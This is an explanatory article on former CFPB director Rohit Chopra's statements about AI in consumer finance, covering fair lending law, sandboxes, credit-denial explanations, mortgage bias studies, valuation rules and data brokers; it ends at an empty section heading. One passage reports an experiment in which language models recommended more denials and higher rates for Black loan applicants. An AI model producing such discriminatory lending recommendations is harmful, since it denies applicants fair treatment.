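# Rohit Chopra's public statements on AI as CFPB Director, 2021–2025

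## Chopra's office and his claim that AI is not exempt from existing law

Rohit Chopra directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes and enforces federal rules for consumer finance, from October 2021 until President Donald Trump dismissed him in February 2025. During those years, banks, lenders and technology companies used algorithms to make more of their decisions about customers, and generative AI (software that produces text, voices and images) came into general use. Chopra's central public claim about AI, which he repeated in several forms, was that a company using it must obey the same consumer and civil rights laws as any other company.

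### The bureau and its director

Congress created the CFPB through the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2026), the bureau may write regulations under 19 federal consumer laws, most of them older than the bureau. It can also examine companies and bring enforcement cases. It has primary responsibility for consumer compliance at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Outside banking, it can supervise mortgage companies, payday lenders and private education lenders of any size, larger firms in other consumer finance markets, and any firm whose conduct it has reasonable cause to think risky for consumers. Car dealers, estate agents and insurers are mostly outside its authority. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual votes in Congress. A single director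 runs it for a term of up to five years. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the President can dismiss the director at will.

Chopra helped launch the CFPB and became its student loan ombudsman in 2011. Trump later picked him for a Democratic seat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deception and unfair competition across most of the economy. As a commissioner from 2 May 2018 to 12 October 2021, according to his FTC biography, he pressed for tougher penalties on repeat offenders and opposed settlements in which a company paid no money and admitted no fault. The Senate confirmed him as CFPB director by 50 votes to 48, according to Ballotpedia's *Rohit Chopra*. As director, he also sat on the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators that monitors threats to the whole financial system. Boak (2025) reported in *Trump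 fires Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that Chopra learned of his dismissal from an email, with more than a year and a half of his term left.

### The laws he relied on

Most of what Chopra said about AI relates to a few laws. One is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. Its central section, *Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code, bars creditors from discriminating in "any aspect of a credit transaction" on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. A lender normally has thirty days to answer a completed application. If it refuses credit, revokes it or worsens the terms, the Act entitles the applicant to a statement of the specific reasons, called an adverse action notice.

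The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers reports that companies compile about consumers and others use to judge them, such as credit reports and tenant-screening reports. The Act imposes duties of accuracy on those who compile the reports, restricts who may use them and for what, and lets consumers dispute mistakes.

The ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices is much less specific and covers any consumer financial product. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024), the CFPB can call an act unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An abusive act materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of their ignorance, weak position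 or reasonable trust in the company. The section does not define deception, but in practice regulators look for a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision.

### How the claim widened

In April 2023 the CFPB, the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. In it, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices. They warned that discrimination can result from skewed data, models whose workings even the developer may not understand, and designers who misjudge how others will use a system. According to its closing note, the statement is unenforceable and creates no new rights or obligations,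 which is consistent with its claim that existing law already applies.

Chopra's own speech that day, *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, was about discrimination. He said that "there is no exemption in our nation's civil rights laws for new technologies" that discriminate unlawfully. He spoke of "so-called" artificial intelligence and of technology "marketed as" artificial intelligence, and he continued to use such phrases. This wording fits his argument that the law applies to what a company does, whatever it calls its software.

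In the CFPB's press release from the same day, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Chopra promised in the release to work with the other agencies to root out discrimination, whatever tool or system causes it.

By November 2023, Chopra had extended his argument beyond civil rights law. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, he told the Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of financial regulators, that existing laws had no "fancy new technology" carveout in the United States or in most of the other countries represented. He added that American lenders had used advanced computational methods, including credit scores, for decades.

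Chopra made the statement closest to Khan's on 12 June 2024, in reply to Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. Rounds asked for a yes or no on whether a company must abide by the FCRA, the Fair Housing Act and ECOA regardless of the technology it uses. "There is no AI exemption in any of those statutes," Chopra replied. Rounds summed up that they were all subject to existing regulation. The exchange appears in the transcript of the Senate Banking Committee's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

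Nobody on the committee objected, and there was little to object to. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2023), a summary by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, senators of both parties had worried about weak compliance with existing consumer law at another hearing nine months earlier, while Republicans asked for tailored rules and a "pro-innovation" approach. The agreement may be shallow, because Chopra saw the absence of an exemption as a reason to enforce more, while someone wary of regulation can see it as a reason to write no new rules.

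The fullest statement of the argument comes from two of Chopra's senior advisers, Seth Frotman, the CFPB's general counsel, and Erie Meyer, its chief technologist. In August 2024 they signed the CFPB's letter responding to a Treasury request for views on AI in finance. They quoted Chopra's "fancy new technology" line and built their case around it.

### The steps of the argument

ECOA binds "any creditor", and the unfairness test is based on injury to consumers, so both apply whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network made the decision. ECOA's text supports Chopra's claim more strongly than he usually pointed out. In 1976 Congress amended the Act to let lenders consider age in an "empirically derived credit system", provided the system is statistically sound and does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. In 2010 it listed automated valuation models among the home valuations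 that a mortgage applicant has a right to see. Congress therefore knew about statistical decision-making and legislated for it, making only a narrow allowance. The exemptions in Dodd-Frank are likewise for particular industries, such as car dealing, and not for kinds of technology.

Frotman and Meyer wrote that if a firm cannot use a new technology lawfully, it "should not use the technology". This applies most obviously to black-box models, whose reasons nobody can see. A lender that cannot extract the specific reasons for a refusal from such a model must still give them to the applicant, as the CFPB had already said in its guidance on credit denials. Frotman and Meyer applied the same thinking to the fraud-risk scores that outside vendors sell to banks. They argued that these vendors typically fall under the FCRA because their scores help determine who gets an account or a loan, and that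 the need to stop fraud never excuses a violation.

They went further on discrimination, writing that courts had held that the decision to use an algorithm can itself be a policy that produces unlawful bias. They extended this to ECOA. They cited one decision for the holding, a 2023 federal district court ruling in a case against the insurer State Farm. That is weak support for a general rule about lending, though it does show that at least one court accepted the reasoning in a related field.

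Frotman and Meyer also made an economic argument against an "Uber" model of consumer finance, in which a firm offers a service without complying with the law and waits for the legal system to catch up. They argued that if regulators allow this, money flows into evasion and firms that break the law gain an advantage over those that pay for compliance, whereas uniform enforcement makes firms compete on price and quality. Chopra had made the point in April 2023, when he said that irresponsible uses of AI threatened "law-abiding nascent firms" as well as consumers, and he repeated it to the Senate in 2024.

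This is plausible as reasoning about incentives, since a lender that skips its tests for discrimination saves money that an honest rival spends. But Frotman and Meyer gave no measurements of the effect on innovation, and their argument depends on firms being able to tell in advance what the law requires. When firms can't tell, strict and equal enforcement may also deter them from offering products that would have turned out to be legal. Regulators created sandboxes mainly to address that worry.

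### The dispute over sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox relaxes rules for an individual firm while it tries out a new product, usually through a no-action letter, in which the regulator promises not to pursue the firm over specified conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) traces the CFPB's policy through two changes of leadership. The bureau adopted no-action letters in 2016 and gave one in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender that used applicants' education and work history to judge their credit. From 2018, a new Office of Innovation streamlined the process and granted ten letters or similar orders. Under Chopra, the bureau ended both the no-action letter policy and its main sandbox policy in September 2022, keeping only a programme for testing consumer disclosures.

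Chopra gave the Global Financial Innovation Network three findings from the bureau's review:

- Firms used their special status to suggest to investors and the public that the regulator had endorsed them or given them exclusive rights.
- Firms did not fully keep to the terms of the immunity they received.
- The programmes did not appear to promote innovation across the market.

The evidence in a policy statement the CFPB later published in the Federal Register (2025) is stronger on some of these points than on others. On endorsement, the bureau found evidence suggesting that Payactiv, which offers workers advances on their wages, was using the bureau's approval in marketing to imply that the CFPB backed its product. After the bureau told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval, the firm asked it to do so.

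Upstart is a less clear example. According to the CFPB, its letter committed the bureau not to enforce ECOA against Upstart over the company's use of AI in underwriting, but outside observers appear to have read it as confirmation that the model complied. The bureau extended the letter in November 2020, and Upstart went public the next month at an initial market value of $1.88 billion. In 2021 it originated 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. An independent monitor, which Upstart had accepted after nonprofit groups complained, found that Upstart's model produced "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. The monitorship ended in an impasse over how to assess compliance.

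This is a good argument against attaching a regulator's name to a model before anyone has settled whether the model is lawful. It is weak evidence that firms broke the terms, because Upstart did apply for permission when it wanted to change its model substantially, as the letter required. The CFPB lacked the time to review the changes, and Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could move faster. The firm's growth also does not show how much the letter contributed. Other companies had similar models and no letter, which the CFPB took as a sign of unfair advantage, but Upstart may have had the better business.

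Supporters of sandboxes say that a start-up with an unfamiliar product may not know how a law written for paper applications will apply to it, and that the risk of a lawsuit can stop it from finding out. A supervised trial lets it learn, with consumer safeguards and often a duty to compensate people it harms. Customers may gain new products and lower prices. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 World Bank count of 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 countries, and notes that Dodd-Frank makes access and innovation one of the CFPB's objectives. State attorneys general wrote on both sides, some welcoming the certainty and others objecting that the CFPB's policies undercut the states. Members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced bills to create AI sandboxes at the financial regulators and to restore the CFPB's 2019 policies by statute.

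Some people have proposed a compromise, a regulatory "beach", which is a safe harbour open to every firm that offers a given product. Chopra's bureau came close to this in January 2025, when it reopened applications for no-action letters and sandbox approvals days before the change of administration. Applicants for a no-action letter had to show an unmet consumer need. The CFPB would invite their competitors to apply on the same topic and would not approve a topic for one firm alone. Recipients could not advertise the letter. Firms that had faced prosecution for breaking federal consumer finance law in the previous five years could not apply, and neither could former CFPB lawyers acting as outside counsel.

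An applicant also had to explain how consumers would gain if the CFPB let it sell the product "without compliance with the law at issue". The wording is odd, given that the agency's staff had told the Treasury five months earlier that firms must comply when they adopt new technology. The two positions are compatible, since a no-action letter leaves the law standing and cannot bind states or private plaintiffs. But the wording suggests that by the end of his tenure Chopra objected less to relief from enforcement than to relief for a single firm. The Consumer Bankers Association complained that the bureau had made the changes without public comment or even a press release. The CFPB withdrew the sandbox policy in May 2025, as NCLC's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) notes.

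### Intent

At a hearing on 30 November 2023, during a discussion of whether AI could set off a financial panic, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, suggested to Chopra that a law can apply to AI and still fail to catch offenders. Many financial offences require proof of intent, and Warner suggested that a trader could blame the software and say, "I had no intent, I simply told the tool to make money." Law360's *CFPB's Chopra Warns AI Could Spark Flash Crash, Bank Runs* (2023) reports that Chopra agreed and said intent-based standards would be "almost useless" for certain uses of generative AI.

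He answered that American law has long prohibited deception and unfairness, and that these prohibitions do not necessarily require intent. The statute supports this claim for unfairness. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong information about a fee and they lose money. The CFPB has to show that the injury was substantial, that customers could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the chatbot's benefits do not outweigh it. It does not have to show what the bank intended or whether software can intend anything.

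This only partly answers Warner, though. The CFPB's power over unfair and deceptive conduct covers dealings with consumers over consumer financial products. A hedge fund whose trading model crashes a market has no such dealings, and the rules it might have broken belong to other agencies. Some of those rules require intent. Chopra's general claim still holds, but how much it helps depends on which existing law applies.

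### A new agency and new powers

Some in Washington were then discussing a dedicated AI regulator, which could address any gaps in existing law. Chopra was doubtful about the idea but did not reject it outright. In July 2023 he told Axios that sector regulators would still have to deal with new technology in their own fields, and asked what new tools such an agency would have. That November, at an Axios event covered in Axios' *CFPB's Chopra*, he said that anyone who wanted a new agency would "have to keep the existing ones, too". He argued that AI affects everything from national security to mergers, and that no single body could easily cover all of it. He also said that Congress had created the CFPB because nobody was accountable for protecting consumers, and that advocates of a new agency should first work out what they wanted it to achieve.

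In the speech in which he denied that AI had any carveout from existing law, Chopra also said that "many new approaches may be necessary", and that fraud, manipulation, privacy and financial stability might strain regulators' current legal capacities. In June 2024 he asked the Senate to put stronger protections for financial data into law. The CFPB also had to be able to detect violations, so it hired specialists in data science and AI, which Chopra admitted was "not without its challenges", and invited engineers inside companies to report misconduct.

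### Whether a law applies, and what it requires

Few people dispute that ECOA covers a lender that uses AI. They disagree about what the Act requires of that lender, including how specific the reasons for a refusal must be when a model weighs hundreds of variables. Frotman and Meyer wrote that robust testing of lending models should cover disparate impact, meaning unequal and unjustified effects without proof of intent, and should include a search for less discriminatory alternatives. ECOA's central section mentions neither, so a lender can accept that AI is not exempt from existing law and still reject both demands.

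Chopra's answers at the June 2024 hearing showed that a law can apply without settling whom it protects or who is liable. Minutes before asking about AI, Rounds asked whether the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments, protects people whom a fraudster tricks into sending the money themselves. Nobody doubted that the Act applied to electronic payments, but Chopra called the question "pretty technical", said the line between fraud and scams was "a little bit blurry", and offered to answer in writing. He added that generative AI was making such frauds more complicated. Shortly afterwards, Senator Tina Smith of Minnesota asked about algorithms that wrongly reject tenants, and whether a landlord remains accountable for a black box. Chopra said yes, but added that the AI company, the screening firm and the landlord could each be at fault, "depending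 on the circumstance".

After Chopra left office, the FTC under the Trump administration also proposed applying the ordinary law of deception to AI, but it read that principle very differently. In July 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) described the proposed policy statement, under which a developer that makes a model's outputs less accurate may be deceiving consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its fellow commenters, who have long urged the FTC to police genuine deception in technology markets, asked it to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and would make the government a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

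## Algorithms in lending: bias, explanations and credit scores

Ten days after leaving the FTC, Chopra joined Attorney General Merrick Garland to announce a settlement over redlining, the practice of denying or discouraging credit in neighbourhoods because of their residents' race or origin. Federal agencies accused Trustmark National Bank of aiming its services at majority-white neighbourhoods of Memphis, Tennessee, between 2014 and 2018. According to The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement*, the bank admitted no fault. Under the proposed terms, it would pay a $5 million penalty and put $3.85 million into a fund to subsidise loans in Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

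Chopra called the case "a form of redlining that we have seen for decades", and his account of it did not involve software. But in *Remarks of Director Rohit Chopra at a Joint DOJ, CFPB, and OCC Press Conference*, he also warned of "digital redlining, disguised through so-called neutral algorithms", and of "robo-discrimination". The second phrase recalled the robo-signing scandals of the previous financial crisis, when mortgage companies approved foreclosure papers in bulk without reading them. He did not name any lender that had practised digital redlining.

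### How a model without race data can reproduce bias

In *Introductory Remarks of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020), Chopra told the National Fair Housing Alliance that "machines crunching numbers" might seem capable of removing human bias but "can't". At the Trustmark event a year later, he kept the sentence but changed its ending to "that's not what is happening". He used the new version again in April 2023, with the same statistic and the same image of "black boxes behind brick walls". The new ending is easier to defend because it describes what lenders are doing rather than what algorithms can ever do, but it needs evidence. In 2021 he conceded that "algorithms can help remove bias", though he said that black-box underwriting models were not doing so.

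Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans and leaves out race. In a segregated city, each applicant's neighbourhood still gives the model much of the same information. If the lender removes neighbourhood too, the other inputs can still reflect past discrimination. Someone who lost a job through discrimination may have missed card payments, which lowers their credit score and so counts against them in the model. House prices can also reflect past discrimination. Chopra cited a 2018 study that put the median home value in formerly redlined areas at $276,000, against $325,000 in the surrounding areas. A valuation model trained on sale prices will tend to reproduce that difference.

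Most American mortgage applications pass through automated underwriting systems, programs that recommend whether a lender should approve a loan. The main ones belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and to the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages. These programs are not allowed to use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. Even so, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, calculated that if lenders had followed the programs' recommendations in 2018 and 2019, the denial rate would have been about 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants.

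Chopra was right that leaving race out of lending algorithms does not produce equal outcomes. It is harder to say whether the gap is unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of race, which these algorithms cannot do directly. Disparate impact depends on whether the lender can justify the factors that produce the gap, for instance because they predict default. Chopra relied heavily on disparate impact because, as he said in 2020, direct evidence of racist intent is rare.

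### The 80% figure

Chopra's main evidence, in 2021 and 2023, was an analysis of 2 million mortgage applications. He said it found that Black families were "80% more likely to be denied by an algorithm" than white families with similar financial and credit backgrounds. The figure came from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology.

Martinez (2021) explains the method in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*. The Markup's reporters started with more than 17 million applications in the public records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act for 2019. They kept the 2.43 million applications for conventional mortgages, which no government agency insures, where the buyer planned to live in the home and the lender either made or denied the loan. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes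 the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Its 17 variables included race, income, loan size, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to the home's value. With the other variables held constant, the odds of denial for Black applicants were 1.8 times those for White applicants, compared with 1.7 times for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

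This improved on earlier work. Lenders had long said that debt, loan-to-value ratio and credit score would explain the racial gap, and the government had only recently begun to publish data on debt and loan-to-value ratio. Including those data did not eliminate the gap.

But Chopra's description went beyond the study in two ways. The reporters had no credit scores or credit histories, so they could not compare families with similar "credit backgrounds". The omission matters because credit scores differ by race. Martinez notes that among applicants for conforming conventional mortgages, the median score was 724 for Black applicants and 759 for White applicants.

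The words "by an algorithm" have even less support. The records show the lender's final decision and the underwriting program used, but not the program's recommendation, which the lender can override. Nobody could tell from them whether a person or a program was responsible for a given denial, and The Markup itself wrote that *lenders* were more likely to deny Black applicants.

The industry objected mainly to the missing credit data. The Mortgage Bankers Association said regulators had made clear that gaps in denial rates in these records alone "cannot be used to assess fair lending". Fairway, one of the lenders The Markup singled out, said its own analysis controlled for credit and found no significant disparities.

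Chopra replied that this defence "illuminates the problem", because outsiders could not see how the algorithms worked. That is a reasonable answer to a lender that asks people to trust a secret model, but a poor one about credit scores, which lenders were already reporting to the CFPB. As The Markup pointed out, the CFPB withheld the scores and the programs' recommendations from the public to protect applicants' privacy. Chopra's own agency was therefore responsible for part of his brick wall. The CFPB also had better evidence than the figure he chose. According to Martinez, it had found higher denial rates for people of colour even with credit scores held constant.

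### What the confidential records showed

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, economists in the Federal Reserve System, had access to the withheld data. They studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including credit scores and the underwriting programs' recommendations. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. Controlling for the programs' recommendations reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Adding controls for credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, location and lender reduced it to 2 points.

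A relative figure such as "80% more likely" is hard to compare with a gap in percentage points, so it helps to apply both to the same starting denial rate. Suppose lenders deny 80 of every 1,000 White applicants. Read literally, "80% more likely" means they deny 144 of every 1,000 similar Black applicants. But logistic regression compares odds, which are denials divided by approvals. For White applicants, the odds are 80 ÷ 920, or 0.087. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 0.157, which converts to a probability of 13.5% (0.157 ÷ 1.157), or 135 denials per 1,000.

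| Size of the racial gap | Black applicants denied per 1,000 | Gap in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% more likely, read literally | 144 | 6.4 | 80% |
| Odds 1.8 times as high | 135 | 5.5 | 69% |
| 2 points higher | 100 | 2.0 | 25% |

The comparison is rough because the economists included refinancing and government-backed loans and The Markup did not. Still, most of the gap Chopra cited probably reflects information The Markup lacked. The remaining gap is not trivial, since 20 extra denials per 1,000 makes the denial rate a quarter higher than the rate for White applicants.

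Some of the remaining 2 points may also have an innocent explanation. Among the 100 largest lenders, those that were stricter with White applicants tended to have larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants, while the least strict had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues infer that some lenders apply tougher standards to factors missing from the records, such as cash reserves. But lenders were also more likely to reject a minority applicant whom the program had approved, and to approve a White applicant whom it had not. Chopra's phrase "by an algorithm" describes those decisions poorly, because the lenders were departing from the program's advice, although a lender's stricter standards may themselves be automated.

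ABA Banking Journal reported the study's result under the headline *Fed study finds 'limited role' for racial bias in mortgage lending*. The headline is fair if "bias" means disparate treatment. The economists left disparate impact out of their main question, and they warned that lenders' extra standards may hurt minority applicants without full justification when the government bears most of the risk. Controlling for credit scores also assumes that the scores are an acceptable basis for comparison, which Chopra doubted. The economists disagreed with him more directly on policy, writing that more vigorous enforcement could do little to narrow the remaining gaps, but that discrimination might return if enforcement weakened.

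There is better evidence that newer kinds of AI can treat applicants unequally. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment by Donald Bowen and three co-authors, who gave language models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, though the researchers found that the disparities could be eliminated. This is disparate treatment by software, but the researchers supplied the applicant's race, which the mortgage programs of 2019 did not use.

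### Reasons for a refusal

Chopra's demand that lenders explain their decisions does not depend on the 80% figure. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued in May 2022, the duty to give specific reasons also covers decisions made with black-box models. In a CFPB press release (2022) issued the same day, Chopra said an applicant's right to an explanation "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm".

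Some lenders use a second program to estimate which inputs lowered an applicant's score. Its explanations can sound plausible to the applicant but be wrong about how the score was calculated. The CFPB did not forbid this practice, but noted that such explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with the least interpretable models. This is probably the most demanding part of the guidance.

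The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, issued in September 2023, addressed how specific lenders must be about their reasons for denying credit. The bureau publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and lenders had been able to tick the relevant ones. The circular said that ticking the closest reason is not enough if it is not the real one. For example, if a model rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason to give.

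In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the Global Financial Innovation Network*, Chopra used another of the circular's examples, in which a card company lowers a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. The company could not simply give "purchasing history" as the reason. According to the circular, it would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. In a similar case in 2008, the FTC alleged that the lender CompuCredit had cut credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

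A customer who learns this can correct a mistake, change her habits or object to the practice. She may still not learn why pawn shops matter, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. One customer's notice also cannot show a pattern across racial groups. The circulars were not directly binding, since they set out the bureau's interpretation of ECOA and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's entry for it.

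### The search for less discriminatory models

Finding a pattern across groups requires testing the model itself. Lenders can often build several models that predict default about equally well but reject different people. Suppose one model approves 70% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The lender removes or reweights some inputs, retrains the model, and gets almost the same accuracy with approval rates of 69% and 56%. The second model is a less discriminatory alternative. Under disparate-impact reasoning, a lender that could have used it will struggle to justify keeping the first.

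In March 2022 the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), the advocacy group Upturn and Zest AI, a company that sells credit models, asked Chopra to make sure that lenders searched for alternatives to their models. They argued in their letter, NCRC's *CFPB Tools for Ensuring That Creditors Do Not Rely on Discriminatory Models* (2022), that effective testing has to include both looking for alternatives and adopting them. The CFPB took this up mainly through its examiners. In its report on fair lending in 2023, published in the Federal Register (2024), it said that examiners had assessed whether institutions searched for alternatives to the models they used.

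The findings closest to Chopra's original warning appeared in January 2025, weeks before his dismissal. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at certain credit card lenders, and that some scoring models had contributed to the disparities. Unlike The Markup's data, these examinations connected the disparities to particular models. The CFPB told the lenders to look for alternatives, and its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) applied the same expectation to traditional scoring models and to technology "marketed as AI".

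Lenders still lacked a written standard for when and how to search, or for how much accuracy to give up to narrow a gap. Consumer Reports' *Consumer groups call on CFPB to protect consumers from discriminatory algorithms* made this complaint in June 2024, noting that CFPB staff had mentioned the searches several times without giving such guidance. The criticism was awkward for the CFPB because it was demanding transparency from lenders.

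### Automated home valuation

Home valuation was the only area where Chopra's warnings about biased algorithms led to a binding rule on the models themselves. Mortgage lenders use a home's estimated value to decide how much to lend, so if an automated model undervalues homes in Black neighbourhoods, buyers there may be unable to borrow enough, however good their credit.

In April 2023 Chopra promised rules with basic safeguards against discrimination. The CFPB and five other agencies completed them in June 2024. As Goodwin's *CFPB Issues New Rule on Use of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explains, the Dodd-Frank Act had directed them to write quality standards for these models, so the project was not Chopra's invention. Debevoise's *Federal Regulators Approve New Rule on AI Use and Bias Risks* (2024) lists five aims that mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages for investors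 must build into their controls:

- accurate estimates
- protection against manipulation of data
- avoidance of conflicts of interest
- random testing and review
- compliance with nondiscrimination law.

The automated valuation model (AVM) rule (Alston & Bird, *CFPB and Other Federal Agencies Finally Adopt AVM Rule*, 2025) took effect on 1 October 2025, after Chopra had left the CFPB.

### Whether the warnings would keep people out

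Three months after the Trustmark event, Berry (2022) reported in *CFPB Warnings of Bias in AI Could Spook Lenders* that experts feared Chopra's comments would discourage lenders from using AI to analyse nontraditional data, such as rent and utility payments. This could hurt some of the people he wanted to protect. NCRC's *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the Executive Order on AI* cites CFPB researchers' estimate that 45 million Americans have no credit record or too little recent information for older methods to score them. A lender that sees only past loans may have no basis for assessing a tenant who has paid rent on time for ten years.

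Berry's article said Chopra believed that algorithms can never be free of bias. At the Trustmark event, he had said only that "we should never assume that algorithms will be free of bias." A nervous compliance department might still react the same way to either version, and vague warnings can deter more than precise rules do. The experts were making a prediction in January 2022, and Berry gave no count of lenders that had dropped a product. The CFPB's guidance also distinguished between kinds of new data. Its 2023 circular cited an earlier statement by regulators that cash-flow data, which record money entering and leaving an account, may carry less risk than other kinds.

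Chopra criticised the FICO credit score, which has dominated American lending for decades, at FinRegLab's first AI symposium on 21 November 2024 (FinRegLab, *The Future We Make*). The agenda allotted him ten minutes (FinRegLab, 2024). In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the FinRegLab AI Conference*, he said that the scores penalise people without credit histories, are opaque, do not predict well enough and cost mortgage lenders too much. In his speech, according to American Banker, he cited public reports that the price had risen by 700% to 800% in a few years.

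Chopra argued that FICO kept its position because lenders sell many of their loans to investors, who want one standard measure of risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had strengthened that demand by requiring FICO scores. A better private model would therefore not be enough to displace FICO. He proposed that regulators and companies use AI to build a new standard score as a "market utility". Its code would be open source, its users would share the cost of updating and testing it, and the public could see its main inputs. In the spoken version he added that the testing should check for discrimination.

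Zest AI, which co-signed the 2022 letter, welcomed the speech in *CFPB calls for use of AI, break with traditional scoring methods*. The company had a commercial interest in lenders moving away from traditional scores, although a free public model might also have competed with its products.

Chopra did not say who would run the proposed utility or settle disputes over which data to include. Publishing a model's code does not make clear how it reaches a score, so a lender using a complex open-source model could still struggle to write an accurate refusal notice. A single standard would also spread any error across the whole market and could recreate the dependence on one score that he disliked about FICO.

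Even so, the speech suggests that Chopra did not think lenders should avoid AI. He criticised both machine learning and FICO's decades-old formula because people could not see how they were being judged. A speaker on a podcast from the think tank Brookings (2025) made a similar criticism of FICO, calling it an early form of AI, "pretty dumb and pretty bad", and saying that not even FICO could tell him whether opening a new credit card would raise or lower his score. Chopra was sceptical of claims that algorithms were neutral, and of companies that profited from keeping them secret. He was willing to have the government help build a better algorithm, but proposed this less than three months before he lost his job.

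## Personal data, Big Tech and generative AI

Chopra worried about who collected the personal data used to judge borrowers, as well as what lenders did with it. He argued that AI makes personal data more valuable, so companies collect more of it. The largest technology companies can collect the most, which gives them power over how people pay and over decisions that affect them. In his 2023 *Opening Statement of Director Rohit Chopra before the House Committee*, he asked whether the country would use technology to protect privacy and competition, or keep moving toward a surveillance system "fully automated and controlled by a handful of firms".

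### Data brokers

In *Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at White House Roundtable* (August 2023), Chopra said that AI and other predictive systems depend on "massive amounts of data about our daily lives", which gives companies a financial reason to watch people more closely. He compared modern data brokers, which collect personal data from many sources and sell it, with the companies that Congress investigated in 1969. Those companies kept files on millions of Americans' finances, bill payments and habits, with almost no oversight. Congress responded in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA).

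The history supports the comparison. According to the CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024), the members of one trade association held files on more than 110 million people by the late 1960s. Many credit bureaus forbade lenders to tell applicants that a credit report was the reason for a refusal. A reporter using a fictitious company's name requested one report from each of 20 bureaus and got 10. Similarly, researchers at Duke University were recently able, with almost no vetting, to buy data from brokers on the income, net worth and credit ratings of identified service members.

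It is less clear how much AI contributes to the problem. More than a decade ago, brokers were already selling lists with titles such as "Rural and Barely Making It", which appealed to companies offering high-cost loans. The CFPB mentioned that brokers use data to train machine learning systems, but only alongside older uses such as advertising and people-search websites. In the CFPB's press release on its proposed rule, Chopra spoke of "scamming, stalking, and spying", all of which are possible without AI.

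In August 2023 Chopra highlighted two proposals. One would generally treat a company that sold data on payment history, income or criminal records as a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's term for a business such as a credit bureau. The company would then have to follow the Act's rules on accuracy, disputes and permitted uses.

The other proposal concerned "credit header" data, meaning the name, date of birth, Social Security number and other identifiers at the top of a credit report. Much of the broker market relies on identifiers from the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Chopra wanted to restrict sales of this data because buyers can use it to find people who do not want to be found, such as survivors of domestic violence.

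### The proposed rule

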